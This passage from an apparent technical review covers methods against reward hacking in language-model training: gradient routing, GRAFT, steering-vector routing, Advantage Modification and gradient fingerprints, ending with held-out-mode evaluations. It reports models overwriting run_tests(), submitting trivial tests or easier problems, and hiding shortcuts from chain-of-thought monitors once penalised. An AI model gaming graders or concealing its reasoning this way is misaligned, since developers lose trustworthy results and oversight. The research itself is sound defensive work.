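The same problem affects developers who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that adding a chain-of-thought judge to the reward reduced the judge's recall to near zero, while the model continued to hack at a significant rate.

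Google later produced a milder version of this result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

How much the behaviour itself changed depends on what those percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all the shortcuts taken, someone reading the reasoning would have caught 88.8% of shortcuts before and 63.6% after. The true number of shortcuts would then have fallen by about 46%, which is still an improvement but smaller than 61%. If they are shares of all rollouts, silent shortcuts alone rose by 25 percentage points, and the total fell only if the model initially took shortcuts openly in more than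 41% of rollouts.

On either reading, the drop in open discussion overstates the improvement. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes a broader policy in the model's safety report: Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google does use the monitors' flags to find and repair flaws in its training environments. This keeps the monitors' verdicts out of the training updates, but it repairs only the flaws that the monitors reveal.

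## Routing gradients by labels on the rollouts

Unlike Google's policy, gradient routing uses a detector's verdicts in the training updates, but it does not change the reward. For each sample, the training program chooses which parameters the update may change. Updates from flagged samples go to a part of the network set aside for the unwanted behaviour, and developers delete that part before deployment. A flagged hack therefore earns as much reward as a missed one, so training is less likely to push the model towards hacks that the detector misses. The verdicts can still affect the remaining weights.

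### Masking updates and deleting a region

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method for neural networks in general. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss L, a measure of the network's error, to find how each internal value v contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies each step of that calculation by a weight α, which depends on the data point z_i:

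$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u} \, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

The sum runs over the values u that v feeds into directly. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 stops the data point from changing anything through that connection. The weights don't change how the network computes its output, so every part still contributes to every prediction.

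Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees. They added extra neurons to some layers and, on selected words in the labelled forest stories, steered learning away from the original neurons in those layers. After training, they deleted the extra neurons (ablation) and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

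Leaving forest stories out of the training data gave the most durable removal when every forest story had a label. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than leaving out the labelled stories did, but it made the model worse at other stories. Both methods treated unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones, so routing must have limited what the remaining network learned from them.

### The absorption hypothesis

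Cloud and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis they call absorption. Training on labelled forest stories builds features in the extra neurons that help predict forest text. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories, where they reduce the prediction error. The original neurons then have less error to correct, so they learn less about forests.

A comparison with DEMix, another modular design, supports the middle step. In DEMix, a separate module handles the labelled stories and is not used to predict the unlabelled ones, so it cannot reduce the error on unlabelled stories. Deleting that module removed the model's knowledge of forests only when every forest story had a label.

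Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning. A policy moved around a five-by-five grid and was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. Which of the two it reached was visible to the training program only on randomly chosen squares, and the policy's input showed which squares these were. With a penalty for visible ghosts, the policy learned to avoid them and to walk to nearby hidden ones. For routing, the network had one module for each destination. Episodes with a visible outcome updated only the matching module, and the rest updated the whole network. With only the diamond module switched on, a policy trained with 5% visibility did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

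The policy could have exploited this gap in the labels, as it did under the penalty. But hidden and visible ghosts differ only in visibility, so the labelled examples still covered all of the unwanted behaviour. If a detector misses an entire hack mode, the method has no labelled examples of that mode.

### What happens when labels are missing

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much knowledge gets past the routing. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing its knowledge of Spanish. The removable region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each block. Labelled Spanish stories updated only this region. Unlabelled stories updated the whole network, and stories known to be English trained the rest of the network with the removable region switched off.

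The experimenters then withheld a random share of the Spanish labels. With 20% missing, 144 million Spanish tokens updated the whole network. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the 144 million. This ratio stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the labels missing, and it was higher in smaller models. Filtering would give a ratio of 100% by definition, since a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. However, the ablated model was somewhat worse at English than a model trained with filtering.

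Shilov and colleagues call this ratio "leakage". It measures knowledge that reaches the retained parameters, whereas detector leakage is information that reaches the training method.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption by measuring the size of the updates that test stories would cause without masking. In the removable region, Spanish stories caused much larger updates than English ones. In the rest of the network, the two languages caused updates of similar size, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that little Spanish is learned there. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The model they measured had also trained with perfect labels, so the test shows where updates go once the languages are separate, but not how the separation forms when labels are missing. Ward and colleagues found no strong separation of this kind in exploratory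 reinforcement-learning runs.

### Random omissions and blind spots

If labels are missing at random, the labelled Spanish stories resemble the unlabelled ones, and features learned from the first group fit the second. They may not fit if the detector has a blind spot. For example, a detector that flags only trivial tests never labels a response that replaces the problem with an easier one. Absorption can help with this unflagged hack only if the hack shares features with the flagged one, and knowing the labelling rate is not enough to tell whether it does.

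In one experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the labelling errors were less random. They removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Many articles labelled as medicine or chemistry also contain biology, so whether the labels miss biology depends on an article's content. At equal performance on other topics, routing removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did. However, the same classifier labelled the test articles, so the test could detect biology learned from articles not labelled as biology only where it helped the model predict articles that were.

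In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) withheld labels from half of the training data and also found that routing isolated knowledge better than filtering. In an appendix, they suggest that absorption may explain the advantage, and mention that routing needed a modified architecture to perform well in this setting. They list label errors that depend on the data as an open question.

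### The GRAFT algorithm

Ward and colleagues address blind spots in reinforcement learning with GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). They freeze a pretrained model and add two small groups of neurons to every layer. The quarantine adapter (FORGET) is meant to learn the unwanted behaviour, and the retained adapter (RETAIN) is meant to learn the intended task. Together the adapters add about 0.7% to the parameters of Qwen3-8B, and neither has any effect at the start.

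Low-rank adapters like those in the run_tests() experiments separated the behaviours less well. Ward and colleagues think this is because two such adapters modify the same weight matrix, so unflagged rollouts push both in similar directions.

Each training step runs as follows:

1. The model produces rollouts on the target task with both adapters switched on.
2. With only the retained adapter switched on, it produces further rollouts in an anchor environment, a similar task without the loophole. For the arithmetic task in the main experiment, the anchors were ordinary LeetCode problems.
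3. The detector divides the target rollouts into flagged and unflagged ones.
4. The program computes the advantages. For a target rollout with reward r_i, the formula is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_U}{\sigma}$$

   where μ_U is the average reward of the unflagged rollouts in the group and σ is the standard deviation of all the rewards in it. If the detector flags the whole group, the program uses the average of the whole group. Anchor rollouts get ordinary GRPO advantages.

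5. The program computes a separate gradient for each adapter. Let L_U, L_F and L_anchor be the GRPO losses summed over the unflagged, flagged and anchor rollouts, and N the total number of rollouts:

$$g_{\text{retained}} = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\text{retained}}\left[L_U + 0 \cdot L_F + L_{\text{anchor}}\right]$$

$$g_{\text{quarantine}} = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\text{quarantine}}\left[L_U + 2 \cdot L_F\right]$$

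6. The optimiser applies both updates. The usual optimiser, Adam, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which would cancel the overall change in scale that the 0 and the 2 produce. GRAFT therefore estimates the size from gradients without routing.

After the last step, the developer deletes the quarantine adapter. The anchor rollouts are included because nothing else in the procedure trains the retained adapter on its own, which is how it will run at deployment. On the target task, the reward r_i contains no penalty, so a flagged hack and a missed hack with the same reward have the same advantage.

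### Why flagged rollouts count double

Ward and colleagues double the gradient from flagged rollouts to the quarantine adapter. Without the doubling, a missed hack would update two adapters and a flagged hack only one, so the model would learn flagged hacks about half as fast. Missed hacks would then become a larger share of hacks, as they do under a penalty. Ward and colleagues double the gradient to prevent this imbalance, which would "let the monitor act indirectly as a reward signal".

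A simplified calculation shows when the correction works. For a small step of plain gradient descent with step size η, the log-probability of a rollout with advantage A changes by about

$$\eta A \left(c_R S_R + c_Q S_Q\right)$$

Here S_R and S_Q are the squared lengths of the gradients of the log-probability with respect to the retained and quarantine adapters, and c_R and c_Q are the coefficients from step 5. An unflagged rollout gives S_R + S_Q and a flagged one gives 2S_Q. These are equal only if S_R = S_Q, which is plausible early in training if the adapters are the same size.

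Once the quarantine adapter has specialised, it may respond more strongly to flagged hacks, so the model learns them faster than missed ones. This is the safer error because it favours hacks that the detector flags and that ablation is meant to remove. If the adapter responds less strongly, flagged hacks are still at a disadvantage and some of the indirect penalty remains.

### Where verdicts reach the deployed weights

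The mask is the most direct route. It stops the retained adapter from learning from flagged rollouts, so it affects that adapter much as screening does. The changed average in step 4 makes the two methods even more alike. In the earlier group of eight, with one hack flagged and one missed, μ_U is about 1.79 and σ is 1.5. The table gives each rollout's advantage multiplied by its coefficient.

| Rollout | Number | Screening | GRAFT, retained adapter | GRAFT, quarantine adapter |
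|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 2 | +1.15 | +1.14 | +1.14 |
| Hack that the detector misses | 1 | +1.15 | +1.14 | +1.14 |
| Hack that the detector flags | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2.29 |
| Honest wrong answer | 4 | −0.87 | −0.86 | −0.86 |

Ward and colleagues leave flagged rollouts out of the average reward because these tend to have high rewards. Including them gave the unflagged rollouts a negative average advantage, which made the retained adapter less stable on its own. Ward and colleagues argue that the choice of average does not change what the policy learns in expectation, at least approximately. This is reasonable for the two adapters together, because their combined updates give every rollout about the same weight. It does not hold for the retained adapter alone, because the detector's verdicts determine which rollouts update it.

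The difference can be large when most of the group is flagged hacks. For example, a group might contain six flagged hacks, one missed hack and one honest wrong answer, with rewards of 3.5 for each hack and 0.5 for the wrong answer. The missed hack's advantage is +0.38 when measured against the whole group's average and +1.51 under GRAFT's formula, so the six flags quadruple its effect on the weights that will ship.

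If GRAFT protects the deployed model better than screening does, then either fewer missed hacks occur or each one changes the retained adapter less. Ward and colleagues suggest that fewer may occur because the model, with both adapters on, can already get reward through flagged hacks and so may never discover the others. They also propose two ways that each missed hack could change the retained adapter less. The quarantine adapter may already make missed hacks likely, which shrinks the updates they cause (Ward and colleagues call this inoculation), and absorption may direct more of each update into the quarantine adapter.

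The evidence favours different mechanisms in different experiments. On the arithmetic task, the unflagged hack modes never emerged during training, which is consistent with the model not needing to look for them. But in some of the smaller environments the model used unflagged hacks throughout, so something else must have kept them out of the retained adapter. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

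The verdicts also affect the retained adapter indirectly, through the lack of exploration. They train the quarantine adapter, which then influences the rollouts that the retained adapter learns from. A result that depends on this effect may not carry over to a task where the flagged hack is hard to find or earns less reward than the other hacks.

In six small environments, the detector's verdicts affected the deployed weights through a penalty. The model, SmolLM2-135M, was so weak that Ward and colleagues struggled to design a separate anchor environment, so they used the target task with only the retained adapter switched on. They subtracted 2 points from every flagged anchor rollout. Anchor rollouts made up 128 of the 640 rollouts in each step. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the detector's output therefore determined whether each of 128,000 rollouts was penalised, two and a half times as many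 as in a whole run on the run_tests() task.

This variant trains the retained adapter directly against the detector, although on far fewer rollouts than an ordinary penalty would. Penalising flagged hacks could explain why they disappear from the deployed model, but it does not easily explain a fall in hacks that the detector misses, because it should encourage those. Ward and colleagues also ran a version whose anchors were prompts without a loophole. The deployed model still did not hack, but they could not rule out that its gains on the intended task came from the anchors.

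### What a label-based result can claim

In its main form, GRAFT gives the model no direct reward for evading the detector. This advantage over a penalty follows from the algorithm, whatever hack rate an experiment finds. The variant with penalised anchors lacks this advantage, which also depends on how well the doubled gradient balances the two adapters.

The method still receives labels for every hack mode that the detector flags. On the arithmetic task, the model submits a solution together with the test that checks it, and the detector caught every trivial test. The disappearance of that hack after ablation therefore shows only that routing can put a known behaviour in a part of the model that can be removed. Evidence of generalisation has to come from the two unflagged modes, which are removing a constraint from the test and substituting an easier problem.

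Even then, the result may depend on which modes the detector covers. In one small environment, the model adds numbers and earns extra reward for words such as "indeed" and "actually". GRAFT suppressed this hack, but when Ward and colleagues swapped the words the detector flagged with those it missed, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time.

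## Routing gradients by a vector fixed before training

GRAFT needs a detector that already recognises some of the hacks in the training rollouts, and no such detector exists for a hack nobody has seen. In 2026 wassname, an independent researcher in Perth, Australia, tried to do without one. The idea was to prepare about 20 pairs of hacking and clean solutions before training, compute the direction from clean to hacking in the model's internal states, and route each rollout by how far it lies along that direction. Ward and colleagues cite the work as a concurrent, label-free form of gradient routing. How far it is label-free depends on where the pairs come from and who chose them.

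### From example pairs to a routing decision

Each pair consists of one programming problem with a solution that cheats and a solution that doesn't. The model reads both, and the program records the hidden state, the list of activations at a chosen point in the network. With n pairs, the direction is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(h_j^{\text{hack}} - h_j^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

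Subtracting within each pair cancels whatever the two solutions share, such as the topic of the problem. A rollout with hidden state h then gets the score

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the score is above a threshold, the rollout updates only the quarantine adapter. Otherwise it updates both adapters, as an unflagged rollout does in GRAFT.

Real hidden states have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose there are two pairs:

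| | Hacking solution | Clean solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (5, 6) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Pair 2 | (3, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, 5) |

The average difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so a rollout's score is 0.6 times its first component plus 0.8 times its second. The hacking examples score 7.8 and 7.4, and the clean ones 3.0 and 2.2. Halfway between the two averages is 5.1, a threshold that requires no rollouts at all. Now the model produces four rollouts during training:

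| Rollout | Hidden state | Score | Adapters updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack like those in the pairs | (4, 6) | 7.2 | Quarantine only |
| Ordinary correct solution | (2, 2) | 2.8 | Both |
| Correct solution in an unusual style | (6, 3) | 6.0 | Quarantine only |
| Hack of a different kind | (5, −0.5) | 2.6 | Both |

The third rollout is a false alarm. The fourth differs from the average clean example, (1, 2.5), by (4, −3). This difference is at right angles to v, so the fourth rollout's score equals the average clean score, and would do so even if the difference were ten times as large.

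### The contrast with labels

A vector that scores rollouts is still a detector, and like a label-based method it assesses every rollout. When the labels come from the official tests, each of the 51,200 labels in a run can give the method new information about the target grader. The vector's scores, by contrast, depend only on the rollouts, the model and whatever the developer fixed in advance.

Let X stand for the rollouts together with the model's activations on them, E for the target grader's verdicts, D for the vector's verdicts, and P for everything fixed in advance (the pairs, the layer and the threshold). Since X and P determine D, a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

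$$I(D; E \mid X) \le I(P; E \mid X)$$

where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity provides about another once X is known. However many rollouts the vector scores, its verdicts can't reveal more about E than P already did. Leakage is bounded by how far the pairs overlap with the hack mode under test. Suppose the pairs show solutions that overwrite run_tests(), and the final evaluation counts solutions that overwrite run_tests(). Then the developer has supplied labelled examples of the tested behaviour, and a low hack rate shows only that 20 of them were enough. If the pairs show nothing but hard-coded answers, a fall in overwriting is evidence of generalisation.

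The same inequality covers any detector fixed before training, including a keyword rule. Ward and colleagues' detector for trivial tests is such a rule, but it completely describes one of the hacks in the evaluation. So a vector's advantage comes from the information used to build it, not from its form. X includes whatever the model itself has learned about cheating, which a developer would also have in real use.

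### How labels return

The bound is only useful if the developer fixed P without consulting labelled rollouts. Fitting the direction on the labels breaks this condition most directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) computes a hacking direction from labelled segments of the model's own rollouts. It uses 24 training rollouts, five of which contain no hacking and contribute nothing to the direction. Ward and colleagues compare GRAFT with other methods, including preventative steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. They also compute this vector from labelled rollouts, by averaging the difference between those that hack and those that don't, and choose the layer where adding it makes the untrained model hack most. Neither method routes gradients, but a routing vector built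 this way would depend on labels from the task under test.

The method also uses labels if the developer tries several pair sets, layers or thresholds and keeps whichever does best on labelled rollouts. wassname wrote some pairs by hand, had the model generate others, varied the subject from coding to philosophy, and kept the coding pairs because they performed best. Choosing one of eight sets can convey at most three bits of information from the labels, far less than thousands of verdicts can. But the best of several noisy scores usually overstates true performance, and a developer facing an unknown hack would have no labelled rollouts to choose with.

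The selected pairs classified rollouts badly, and the rejected pairs did even worse, so the selection strengthens this negative finding. However, it is a reason for caution about the partly positive result of the later initialisation experiment, which reused the synthetic pairs.

### How well the vectors classified rollouts

An earlier routing experiment had seemed to work, but a flaw in its set-up made hacks so easy to recognise that even an unrelated direction succeeded. For a fairer test, wassname trained Qwen3-4B on the run_tests() task, saved the first checkpoint at which the model had both solved a problem and hacked one, and used the vectors to classify rollouts from that run. The measure was the F-score with beta 0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall:

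$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The test covered four places in the network. One was the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Another was the weight gradients, the updates that a rollout would cause. The other two were inside the low-rank adapter, which compresses its input to a few numbers and then expands them into its output. The placebo direction came from pairs that contrast vampires with werewolves. The last row shows directions fitted on true labels.

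| Source of the direction | Residual stream | Weight gradients | Adapter, compressed input | Adapter, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Self-generated pairs | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Placebo pairs | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The best score without labels is 0.45. If precision and recall were equal at that score, both would be 45%, so more than half of the rollouts sent to the quarantine adapter would be clean. The score also depends on how common hacks are. Flagging every rollout would score 0.24 if a fifth of them were hacks and 0.45 if two fifths were, so the placebo row is a better baseline than zero.

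Compared with the placebo, the self-generated pairs contain some information about hacking at the adapter's output (0.45 against 0.20) but hardly any in the weight gradients (0.44 against 0.37), where the placebo also scores higher than the hand-written pairs. Even the larger gap may not be reliable, because at the adapter's output the direction fitted on true labels scored only 0.30, well below a direction made without them. Overfitting or a small sample could explain that low score, and either would make other differences of this size doubtful.

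The clearest result comes from the residual stream, where a direction derived from the true labels scored 0.69, equivalent to 70% precision with 65% recall. A single direction can therefore separate the rollouts much better than the one from the pairs did, so the pairs are at least part of the problem. wassname concludes that steering vectors are not precise enough for routing in this environment and reports that full training runs confirmed this.

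### Why false alarms may cost more than misses

Suppose 1,000 rollouts contain 100 hacks, 200 correct solutions and 700 honest failures. One detector has a precision of 90% and a recall of 30%, so it flags 30 hacks and about three clean rollouts. Another has a precision of 30% and a recall of 90%, so it flags 90 hacks and 210 clean rollouts. If those false alarms are spread evenly across the clean rollouts, they include about 47 of the 200 correct solutions. The ordinary F-score weights precision and recall equally, so it gives both detectors the same score. With beta set to 0.5, which gives precision more weight, the first detector scores 0.64 and the second 0.35.

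Under routing, those 47 solutions train only the quarantine adapter, so ablating that adapter deletes what the model learned from them. Once the quarantine adapter can solve problems, it may also absorb learning on the intended task that the retained adapter needs. A missed hack updates both adapters, but absorption may keep much of what the model learns from it out of the retained one.

There is good evidence that routing tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues withheld up to 40% of them with little effect. Ward and colleagues had the detector in their six small environments flag each hack it could recognise with a probability of only 50%, 25% or 10%. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every level. It often reduced hacking considerably even at 10%, although the models were often worse at the intended task.

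Earlier papers on gradient routing varied the share of missing labels but not the share of false alarms, according to wassname, who calls the need for precision a personal inference that nobody has tested. Routing may also tolerate fewer misses with a vector than it did in those experiments, which dropped labels at random. A vector consistently misses any hack whose gradient is at right angles to it, so low recall could matter as much as low precision.

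### Using the vector only to initialise the adapters

Because the vectors were too imprecise to route rollouts, wassname tried removing the gate. In this version, every rollout updates both adapters, and the vector only determines their starting values. One adapter starts from the hacking direction and the other from its negative. If hacking gradients more easily strengthen the adapter that already points towards hacking, absorption should separate the behaviours without any need to classify rollouts. The starting values came from a modified version of CorDA, a method that initialises low-rank adapters using activations from the task.

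After 30 steps of training, the model hacked at a rate of 0.529 with both adapters on. Resetting the quarantine adapter to its starting values lowered this by 63%, to 0.195, with a solve rate of 0.172. In a control run with the signs reversed, the deployed model had a hack rate of 0.22 and a solve rate of 0.15. If the direction mattered, the control should have removed the wrong adapter and left most of the hacking in place.

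wassname sees a partial success and some effect of the sign, but very little separates the two runs. The gaps are 2.5 percentage points for hacking and 2.2 for solving. The evaluation used 32 held-out prompts, so a single prompt is worth 3.1 points. With 32 independent answers per run and a rate of about 0.2, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. If the control also started from 0.529, its hacking fell by 58%, which means that nearly all of the reduction happens whichever adapter the developer deletes.

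There is also a mathematical reason to expect a small effect. A low-rank adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the input and A and B are its two small matrices. In the simplest case, each adapter reads one direction, so A is v in the quarantine adapter and −v in the retained adapter, and B starts at zero in both. Let δ be the gradient of the loss at the layer's output and η the step size. The first updates are then

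$$\Delta B_{\text{quarantine}} = -\eta\,\delta\,(v \cdot x), \qquad \Delta B_{\text{retained}} = +\eta\,\delta\,(v \cdot x)$$

For a new input x′, the quarantine adapter multiplies its update by v·x′ and the retained adapter by −v·x′. The minus signs cancel, so both adapters contribute

$$-\eta\,\delta\,(v \cdot x)(v \cdot x')$$

They learn exactly the same thing, and reversing the signs changes nothing. The real initialisation also used the pretrained weights and the task's activations, which can break the symmetry, but this simple case predicts nearly identical results.

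Deleting an adapter can reduce hacking even without a direction. On the arithmetic task, Ward and colleagues trained a version of GRAFT in which every target rollout updated both adapters. After they deleted one, the model hacked in about 22% of rollouts, while models trained with no intervention hacked in most. That version also trained the retained adapter on anchor rollouts, so deletion may not account for the whole difference. Of the initialisations that wassname compared, only the two with signed directions had an adapter to delete, so the experiment does not show what deletion would do with random starting values.

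### Advantage Modification: a direction used as a penalty

A direction can also be used to change the reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) call their version Advantage Modification. They wrote pairs of sentences for three concepts (shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated) and computed each direction from 60 pairs. None of the pairs is about coding. In one shortcut pair, the first sentence describes a plan to raise a score by closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the second describes a plan to fix the underlying problem.

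During training, the program projects each rollout's hidden state onto the shortcut direction and converts the result to z_i, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. (The paper takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, but rollouts in a group share a prompt and would all score the same there, so the measurement presumably comes later.) Only rollouts with above-average scores lose reward. The additive and multiplicative versions are

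$$r_i' = r_i - \alpha \max(z_i, 0), \qquad r_i' = r_i\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. In the main experiments α is 2.

Wu and Tang trained two small models on LeetCode problems with a run_tests() function that the model could overwrite. As before, a passing response earned 3.5 points and an honest failure 0.5. Without intervention, Phi-4-mini ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. The additive version reduced these rates to 64.8% and 47.8%, and the multiplicative version to 24.9% and 15.1%.

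The formulas explain much of the difference. If half of a group hacks and those rollouts have similar scores, z is about 1 for each hack. The additive version then lowers a hack's reward from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still more than an honest failure earns. In the multiplicative version, α = 2 makes the factor zero or negative for every rollout above the average, and reduces the same hack's reward to about −1.6. This is more than the discount Wu and Tang describe, because it makes the reward negative. With α = 1 the factor stays positive, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 84% of the time.

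Wu and Tang computed the direction without rollout labels, but labels influenced two of their choices. They picked the shortcut concept because, of the three, it tracked labelled hacks most closely in these two models. They also chose α by comparing hack rates and solve rates on Phi-4-mini. Their Qwen3 results are cleaner because neither choice used that model family. The multiplicative version reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in the 4B model and from 75.2% to 16.0% in the 8B model. These results are better evidence for a direction built from unrelated examples than wassname's coding pairs could give, although the evaluation covers only one loophole.

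The shortcut direction also looks like a far better classifier than wassname's vectors. Its AUC was 97%, meaning that a random hack scored higher than a random non-hacking rollout 97% of the time, compared with 51 to 57% for directions such as verbosity and formality. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because wassname tested the vectors near the point where hacking first appeared, and precision falls sharply when hacks are rare, while AUC does not depend on how common they are.

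Wu and Tang also recomputed the directions after ordinary reinforcement learning, with and without the loophole, and found them almost unchanged (cosine similarity of at least 0.99). But neither of those models had been trained against the direction. Wong and colleagues saw activations shift under that kind of training. Advantage Modification also trains against the direction, because a hack with a lower shortcut score keeps more of its reward. Vector-based routing does not change the reward, so it avoids this direct incentive.

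### Gradient Fingerprints: clusters that a judge names

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, start from the rollouts instead of prepared pairs. For each response, they compute the gradient that would make the response more likely, restricted to small adapters on five layers, and compress this gradient into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers. A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups. A judge model, GPT-5.3, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and labels each one as a hack or not, without being told what the loophole is. They treat the group with fewer hacks in its sample as clean, and score every response by its distance to the two centres.

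The labels are therefore 32 verdicts per checkpoint, used only to decide which group to call hacking. This decision provides at most one bit of information, and the rest comes from the structure of the rollouts. The judge was often wrong about individual responses. On the coding task, it rated 94 to 100% of the sampled responses in the clean group as honest, but only 55 to 59% of that group stayed correct when the experimenters replaced the answer hinted at in the prompt with a wrong one. About 9% of the other group stayed correct, so the judge still put the groups in the right order.

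Fingerprints detected hacks with an equally weighted F1 score of 0.77 early in training on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the answer disguised as an ID number. Clustering hidden states from the same layers gave 0.65. Both scores collapsed by step 20, when more than 90% of responses were hacks and two groups no longer matched the two behaviours. The self-generated pairs in wassname's table also did better in gradients than in the residual stream, but the hand-written pairs did worse.

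Wang and colleagues use the scores to screen responses for fine-tuning. They stop reinforcement learning before hacking takes over, sample new responses, keep the correct ones whose scores suggest no hacking, and fine-tune the model on them. On the mathematics task, this raised true accuracy from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for fine-tuning on randomly selected correct responses and 48.4% for training without any loophole. The filter therefore recovered part of the lost accuracy, and about five points of the gain came from the fingerprints.

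### A direction from clean data alone

A developer could also leave out examples of hacking altogether. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first train briefly on clean data and find the K main directions in which each weight matrix changes. During reinforcement learning, they project every gradient G onto those directions:

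$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

The columns of U are the K directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ gives more weight to the directions that changed most. The program does not classify individual rollouts, so it needs no threshold, and the model has no classification to evade.

In a preliminary study on the same kind of mathematics problems with hidden answers, the true reward under ordinary training reached about 0.51 and then fell to zero by the second epoch. When training was restricted to five directions, the true reward was still 0.529 at that point. Deng and colleagues describe the effect as a delay, because runs with five or ten directions stayed free of hacking only until about step 200. Restricting training to a few directions also slows learning of every kind, and a comparison with random directions would show how much of the delay comes from this general slowing.

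The supervision here is the knowledge that the warm-up data is clean. If the data comes from a source that never had the loophole, that knowledge gives no information about the hack. But a developer who makes the data clean by deleting the hidden answers from the prompts must already know where the loophole is.

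## Testing on kinds of misbehaviour the detector never flagged

A developer can test any of these methods for generalisation by withholding all information about some hack modes and checking whether those modes become rarer anyway. The result is meaningful only if the model would otherwise have learned those hack modes.

### The held-out-mode design

The experimenter lists the hack modes that a task allows and builds a detector that flags some of them. The method gets no information about the rest. It receives no verdicts on them, no example pairs and no description in a judge's prompt, and the experimenter doesn't use them to choose settings. After training, the experimenter scores every mode with ground truth.

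Each kind of misbehaviour needs its own score, because the total can fall while a held-out kind becomes more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, also warns against pooling different mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate.

The modes can be hard to separate because one rollout may contain two hacks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 3,632 exploits by AI agents in 331 hackable environments, gives each exploit one or more categories. If a detector flags one category, some flagged rollouts will also contain a hack from a held-out mode. The method then receives labelled examples of that mode, so the experimenter needs to report how often the modes overlap.

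### New problems, new modes and new environments

Held-out prompts are new problems from the same task. They can show that an effect carries over to such problems, but they give no information about tricks the detector misses.

A held-out mode is a different hack, usually in the same task, and a fall in its rate is evidence about hacks the detector misses. A held-out environment changes the task and its grader. Testing in one can support a broader claim, but only if the experimenter also checks which hacks the model uses there, because they may be the ones the detector flagged in training.

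Ward and colleagues tested generalisation to new tasks, but not to new kinds of hack. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts from 232 of the *Terminal Wrench* environments and tested it on the other 99. A random 20% of the hacking transcripts had labels, so every common kind of hack probably had labelled examples. When a prompt told the models to hack, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model did so on roughly 30% of tasks. This is good evidence that a few labels can be enough for new tasks, but it comes from a single seed and doesn't cover kinds of hack that a detector never flags.

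### GRAFT with one of three hack modes flagged

To test held-out modes, Ward and colleagues used the arithmetic task from *Countdown-Code*. The model receives a few numbers and a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98, and must reach the target using each number exactly once. It submits a test along with its solution, and earns the reward if the solution passes that test.

Every prompt allows the three hacks mentioned earlier: substituting a trivial test, removing the check that the solution uses each number once, and switching to an easier problem. The detector flags only the first.

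Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the supervised data from *Countdown-Code*, about 1.2% of which is hacks. This starting model hacked in 4.7% of rollouts: 2.0% trivial tests, 1.6% constraint removal, 0.8% problem substitution and 0.4% other hacks (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

Reinforcement learning without any intervention led to trivial tests in most rollouts, and two of the three runs collapsed. A penalty eliminated trivial tests, but the model learned to remove the constraint check instead and did so in about 26% of rollouts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

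GRAFT ended with less hacking than the starting model. The errors below are standard errors across seeds, and the starting model has none because Ward and colleagues evaluated it only once.

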